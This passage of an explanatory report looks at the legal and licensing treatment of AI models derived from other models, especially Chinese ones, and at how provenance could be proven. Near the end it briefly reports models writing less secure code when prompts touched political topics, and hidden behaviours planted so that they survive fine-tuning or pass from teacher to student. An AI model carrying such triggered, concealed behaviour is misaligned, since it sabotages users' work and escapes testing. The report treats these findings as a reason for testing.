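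Such a duty would depend on honest disclosure unless someone could check the disclosures. An examiner with access to the weights can usually detect an undeclared parent model, even after heavy training. A distilled model inherits no weights, so a rule that covered distilled models as well as fine-tunes would depend much more on training records and on the regulator's power to demand them.

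## Laws and licences that depend on a model's origin

Compute thresholds make a model's legal identity depend on how much training a developer added. Other rules depend on where the model came from, and under some of them no amount of further training makes a difference. Suppose Alder's maker is a Chinese company and Harbour is an American company running Clerk on servers in the United States. An American restriction on Chinese AI may or may not cover Clerk, depending on whether the restriction names a company, a country, or everything derived from a listed model.

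### American restrictions on Chinese models

Section 1532 of the National Defense Authorization Act for 2026, the annual law on US defence policy, already bans "covered artificial intelligence" for the Pentagon and its contractors. The term includes AI "developed by Chinese company DeepSeek or High Flyer" (DeepSeek's parent), according to ETO's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532*, a summary from a Georgetown University research group. It also covers AI from companies that appear on certain lists or are subject to foreign influence. According to WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025), the ban extends to AI systems domiciled in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea.

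According to ETO, the Pentagon had 30 days to remove these systems and can grant waivers for purposes such as research and security testing. The law firm Freshfields says the ban for contractors covers their work on defence and intelligence contracts, so a contractor could presumably still use DeepSeek for other customers.

The words "developed by" fit Alder better than Clerk. R1 1776, released by the American company Perplexity, is a real example of the difficulty. DeepSeek's training produced nearly everything in the model's weights, but Perplexity did the last part of the training. One could argue that Perplexity developed R1 1776, or that anyone who runs it is running AI that DeepSeek developed. A cautious contractor would avoid the model, since the contractor bears the risk of guessing wrong.

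Bills before Congress deal with derivatives more directly. The China FIREWALL Act, which two House members introduced on 1 October 2026, would stop federal agencies from using models developed by "foreign entities of concern" or buying software that relies on such models. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) points out that an American company could lose the government as a customer for an application built on a Chinese model. Harbour could still sell Clerk to law firms, but probably not to the Justice Department.

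Section 1651 of the Senate's defence bill for 2027 has the widest wording about weights. Zhou lists ten companies whose models it would bar from the Pentagon, including Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Huawei. The section would also restrict "derivative models", meaning those substantially derived from a restricted model through fine-tuning, distillation, quantization or merging. If one of the ten companies made Alder, this would cover Clerk regardless of where Harbour ran it or what name Harbour gave it. The provision is not yet law. By mid-October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had passed separate versions of the bill (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*), and Congress still had to agree on one text.

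An amendment printed in the Congressional Record (2025) would have extended beyond weights to data by requiring companies seeking certain Pentagon AI contracts to certify that no data behind their AI systems was "obtained from, derived from, or processed by a Chinese military company". The certification would have covered every AI system a company owned or used. If the US government counted Alibaba as a Chinese military company, a bidder could have been unable to certify because of a model that NVIDIA trained from scratch on data that included text generated by Alibaba's Qwen models.

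The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act instead targets companies for what they have done. FDD Action's *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), an endorsement from an advocacy group, explains that the State Department would publish a list of foreign entities that extract capabilities from closed American models. Those entities could then face sanctions. Harbour already has Alder's weights, so this would probably affect it only if it had to deal with Alder's maker, for example to buy a licence.

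Reuters reported in November 2026 that Trump administration officials had also discussed making US companies disclose on their websites that they use Chinese AI models. The story, reprinted as *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), gives Airbnb as an example of a company the plan would cover. Airbnb runs customised copies of Qwen through American service providers, so officials apparently still consider a model Chinese after it has been fine-tuned or hosted in America. By that standard, Harbour would have to disclose that it uses Alder. A law firm that bought Clerk might have to disclose Alder too, but could do so only if Harbour had told the firm about it. It was unclear whether the plan had much support within the administration.

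### What the House investigation found

Two days after the Reuters story, the House Homeland Security Committee and the House's select committee on China published a joint report, *Beijing's AI Playbook*. It covers Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash, and Anysphere, which makes Cursor. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) summarises roughly the first 20 of the report's 50 pages and finds no allegation in them that any of the three companies had broken a law.

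These companies already use Chinese models in their ordinary business. Airbnb's Qwen-based assistant handles about 80,000 conversations a day, and a separate fine-tuned model summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash counted 25 Chinese model families on which it had spent at least $5,000 in computing costs. Neither company had paid a Chinese developer. Downloading weights requires no contract and leaves no invoice, which helps explain why the committees found such use hard to track.

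The committees' chairmen worry most about copies. In the foreword they describe a model that can be "downloaded once, adapted, renamed, and passed into other products". Composer 2 fits that description. The report's 12 recommendations include a provenance standard and an AI bill of materials. According to Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House*, they also include barring China-developed models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. If lawmakers turned that last recommendation into a ban without defining "developed", they would recreate the ambiguity in section 1532 and might miss renamed copies.

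### Korea's "from scratch" requirement

South Korea's rule is instead meant to reward models that do not descend from foreign ones. In 2025 the science ministry chose five teams for a national project to build Korean AI models with public support. The project excluded fine-tunes of foreign models and required each team to design and pretrain its own. Teams could use open-source technology, but the ministry required them, at minimum, to reset the weights before training so that none of another developer's training remained.

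The ministry announced the results of its first evaluation in January 2026. Naver Cloud scored well enough to continue but was eliminated for failing the independence requirement. Its model used a vision encoder, the part that turns images into numbers, with weights from Qwen. Naver argued that the encoder was replaceable and that it had developed the core of the model itself. NC AI was eliminated because of its scores. LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage advanced to the next stage. Upstage had already answered the accusation about Solar Open with its training logs and checkpoints.

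The Korean criterion is strict about weights, since a single borrowed component was enough to disqualify a team. Composer 2 would fail it no matter how much training Cursor added. But a team could start from random weights, train on a foreign model's answers and still meet the minimum condition, so meeting it does not guarantee independence in other respects.

### Licences that require a name

Kimi K2.5's licence is the permissive MIT licence with one extra clause. Any commercial product that uses the model and has more than 100 million monthly active users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue must "prominently display" the name Kimi K2.5 in its interface. The clause also covers derivative works, so fine-tuning the model doesn't remove the requirement.

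Cursor was well above the revenue threshold. It announced in November 2025 that its annualised revenue had passed $1 billion, or about $83 million a month. The standard licence would have required Cursor to show the name in its interface when it released Composer 2. But the commercial partnership that Moonshot described may have had different terms, so outsiders who haven't seen them can't tell whether Cursor broke the licence.

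Meta's Llama licences require attribution from companies of any size. Under the Llama 3.1 licence, anyone who distributes a model built with Llama must begin its name with "Llama" and display "Built with Llama". Companies whose products had more than 700 million monthly active users when Meta released Llama 3.1 must also ask Meta for a licence, which it can refuse.

These naming clauses seem to work on companies that take them seriously. Of the 46 Nemotron models in Chang and colleagues' behavioural comparison, all nine that descend from Llama have names beginning with "Llama", while only one of the 27 that descend from Qwen has "Qwen" anywhere in its name. The most likely reason for the difference is that many Qwen models come under the Apache 2.0 licence, which has no such naming rule.

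The Llama 3.1 clause also applies to anyone who uses Llama's outputs to train or improve a model. A company that trained a model from random weights, partly on text generated by Llama, could have to call it "Llama" even though it contained none of Meta's weights. The Kimi clause has no similar wording, and it would be harder to argue that a model trained on Kimi's outputs is a derivative work of Kimi.

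Breaches of these clauses are usually discovered because the developer was careless. A leftover model name exposed Composer 2, and outsiders recognised Llama3-V from its answers. Laufer and colleagues found Gemma derivatives under incompatible licences by checking the licences that uploaders state on Hugging Face, which anyone can do. A company that hides the parent model and offers its own model only through a website is much less likely to get caught.

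### A worked definition of "derivative"

The word *derivative* has a different meaning in almost all of these rules. *Two Loops* (2026), from the USCC, the commission that advises Congress on economic and security relations with China, uses it for any model modified from a base model. That definition includes fine-tuned models, but it is unclear whether it includes a student model trained by distillation.

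Cisco's Model Provenance Constitution is more precise. As Cisco explains, it recognises a link between two models if at least one of five conditions holds:

- **Direct descent:** a developer started training from the other model's checkpoint.
- **Indirect descent:** a developer distilled one model from the other.
- **Mechanical transformation:** someone quantized, pruned, merged or converted the model.
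- **Identity:** the files are the same, byte for byte.
- **Transitivity:** a chain of these links connects the two models.

The Constitution also lists eight kinds of resemblance that do not count as a link between models. They include a shared architecture, a shared vocabulary, and separate training runs from the same random seed. The common seed of Kimi K3 and K3.1-Pro would therefore not by itself link them under Cisco's rules.

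A light fine-tune such as Clerk is the easiest case. Clerk descends directly from Alder, and the Constitution sets no minimum or maximum amount of training. If someone later trained Clerk a hundred times longer than Harbour did, the resulting model would still be linked to Alder through Clerk.

A merged model is derived from each of its parents, even one that contributed only 1% of every weight. Such a small contribution would be hard to detect and might have no noticeable effect on behaviour. Section 1651 might not cover the merge if the restricted model was that minor parent, because it covers only models "substantially" derived from a restricted one. Nobody has yet said what share is substantial, but a model merged equally from two parents would presumably be substantially derived from both.

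Distillation is the most contentious case. The Constitution treats a student as linked to its teacher but excludes a model that merely trained on another model's synthetic text, as Chang and colleagues confirm. Yet the two kinds of training can be nearly the same. Suppose the teacher gives each possible next token $v$ a probability $q(v)$, and the student gives it $p(v)$. A developer who has the teacher's probabilities can train the student to minimise

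$$L = -\sum_v q(v)\ln p(v)$$

A developer who has only the teacher's text trains on the token $y$ that the teacher actually wrote, and minimises $-\ln p(y)$. Since the teacher writes each token with probability $q(v)$, the average of this quantity over many samples is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\left[-\ln p(y)\right] = -\sum_v q(v)\ln p(v) = L$$

With enough text, distillation and training on synthetic data push the student towards the same target. They therefore differ mostly in the developer's purpose and in how much of the training text came from the teacher.

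Under the Constitution, NVIDIA's AceReason-Nemotron-7B has links to both Qwen and R1, because its parent is a Qwen model that DeepSeek distilled from R1. But NVIDIA's own base models have no link to Qwen, although NVIDIA has used Qwen to generate training text. Cisco acknowledges that synthetic data can "blur the line between knowledge transfer and original training" and expects to revise the rules.

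The table compares how the rules would treat four models made with the help of a covered model. Several answers are uncertain because no court or regulator has settled them.

| Rule | Fine-tune | Distilled student | Merge with a 10% share | Trained from scratch, partly on its text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 1532 (in force) | Unclear | Probably not covered | Unclear | Probably not covered |
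| China FIREWALL Act (bill) | Probably covered | Unclear | Probably covered | Unclear |
| Section 1651 (bill) | Covered | Covered | Unclear | Unclear |
| Korea's criterion | Disqualified | Probably allowed | Disqualified | Probably allowed |
| Kimi K2.5 naming clause, above a threshold | Covered | Probably not covered | Covered | Probably not covered |
| Llama 3.1 naming clause | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered |
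| Model Provenance Constitution | Linked | Linked | Linked | Not linked |

### Whether a country is a useful label

The House committees and Cisco agree that a publisher's name can hide where a model came from, but they disagree about how much can be concluded from learning that it came from China.

The committees' argument is partly about dependence on Chinese models. They compare the models to Huawei's network equipment, which spread because it was cheap and worked well. Congress later spent $5 billion helping carriers replace it. Some new licences for Chinese models already require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to China's best models. DoorDash told the committees that replacing one deeply embedded model could take up to six months.

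The comparison with Huawei is weaker than it looks. DoorDash also said it could replace most of the others almost immediately, and a model that a company has already downloaded keeps working whatever Beijing decides. Companies depend on China mainly for future versions. That is a problem if no American open model is competitive, and the committees cite a ranking in which the best American one came tenth, behind six Chinese models. But this is a reason to build better American models, and it has little bearing on whether Clerk is safe to use today.

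The committees' argument about behaviour is stronger. Bot Mutiny reports that they cite independent researchers who found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when the prompt mentioned politically sensitive topics. An ordinary coding benchmark wouldn't reveal this fault because it doesn't mention such topics. Fine-tuning might also leave the fault in place. Perplexity's training stopped R1 from censoring its answers, but Perplexity's published tests covered censorship and general ability, not whether political topics made the model's code less secure.

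Chang and colleagues argue that a country label combines risks that require different evidence. The risk that a foreign company might read customers' data or switch off a service depends on who hosts the model and who can update it. Alibaba receives nothing from a copy of Qwen that runs on an American company's own servers, so a rule based on the publisher's country would restrict that copy without reducing this risk. Assessing the risk of an inherited flaw requires evidence about the model's weights, training data and behaviour. A rule based on the publisher's country would miss a flaw that a model released by NVIDIA or Cursor had inherited from a Chinese model.

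They also warn against assuming that further training removes a flaw. In earlier experiments, researchers planted hidden behaviours that survived fine-tuning, and in others they passed specially built ones from a teacher model to a student model. Descent from a flawed model is therefore a good reason to test a derivative, but it doesn't establish that the derivative has the flaw. Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the China committee, similarly told Reuters that risks remain even if American companies run Chinese models on their own infrastructure.

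For most commercial uses, Cisco's approach seems better. A customer-service model on American servers needs good testing and a record of its ancestry, and a ban would add little to either. The case for excluding models by origin is stronger in weapons systems or power grids, because nobody can test every prompt that might trigger a hidden behaviour, and a single failure could be disastrous. American models can't be fully tested either, but their developers answer to American courts. Cisco sells AI security products and so has a commercial interest in more testing, but it accepts that governments can use nationality directly when their aim is sanctions or industrial policy, since neither depends on what is in the weights.

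### What it would take to prove a breach

A rule is easier to enforce if the evidence for a breach is in the weights:

| Rule | Evidence that could show a breach | What would remain uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on models from named developers | Matching hashes for an exact copy, weight tests for a fine-tune | Whether "developed by" covers the fine-tune |
| Section 1651, for distilled students | Training records, or the teacher's service logs | Whether the student learned from the teacher or from similar data |
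| Proposed disclosure duty | An inventory of the company's models, with weight tests | Models inside suppliers' products |
| Korea's criterion | Early checkpoints, training logs, and weight tests on each component | Training on a foreign model's answers |
| Kimi K2.5 naming clause | A weight test, the company's accounts and the product's interface | Private agreements |
| Llama 3.1 naming clause | A weight test and the model's published name | Use of Llama's outputs |

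The standard of proof varies as much as the evidence. In an American civil case, such as a licence dispute, the claimant generally has to show that a breach is more likely than not. An exact weight test can far exceed that standard on the question of shared origin, although the claimant would still need dates or checkpoints to establish which model came first. A black-box test may not reach it. Suppose a test detects 90% of derivatives and wrongly flags 2% of other models. If one accused company in ten really used the claimant's model, the chance that a flagged company did so is

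$$\frac{0.1\times0.9}{0.1\times0.9+0.9\times0.02} \approx 83\%$$

If only one in a hundred did, the chance falls to 31%, and the same test result is no longer enough. The claimant therefore needs a reason for suspicion before running the test, such as a leftover model name.

A contractor that gives the Pentagon a false certificate is liable under the False Claims Act, the main US law against defrauding the government, only if it knew that its claim was false, or deliberately or recklessly ignored the truth. A weight test could show that Clerk contains Alder's weights, but not that a contractor who bought Clerk from Harbour knew it. A supplier's statement naming the parent model would be better evidence of what the contractor knew than any fingerprint.

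The Constitution sets its own, deliberately strict standard of evidence. It accepts official documentation, authoritative third-party analysis, matching hashes or a layer-by-layer comparison of the checkpoints, but not a statistical similarity score by itself. It isn't clear whether an exact test of matching hidden units would qualify. When the evidence is ambiguous, the Constitution treats two models as independent. Cisco's reason is that a false match can immediately lead to a licensing accusation or a security alert, while other checks may still catch a missed link.

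That default suits public accusations, but it would reward concealment if a government used it for procurement. A developer who hid a model's parent would have no documentation to produce, and an examiner without access to the weights would have to call the model independent. Agencies can avoid this by putting the burden of proof on the bidder, as Korea's project largely did by requiring teams to establish their independence. The Pentagon could ask Harbour for Clerk's weights and training records before signing a contract, and buy from someone else if Harbour refused.
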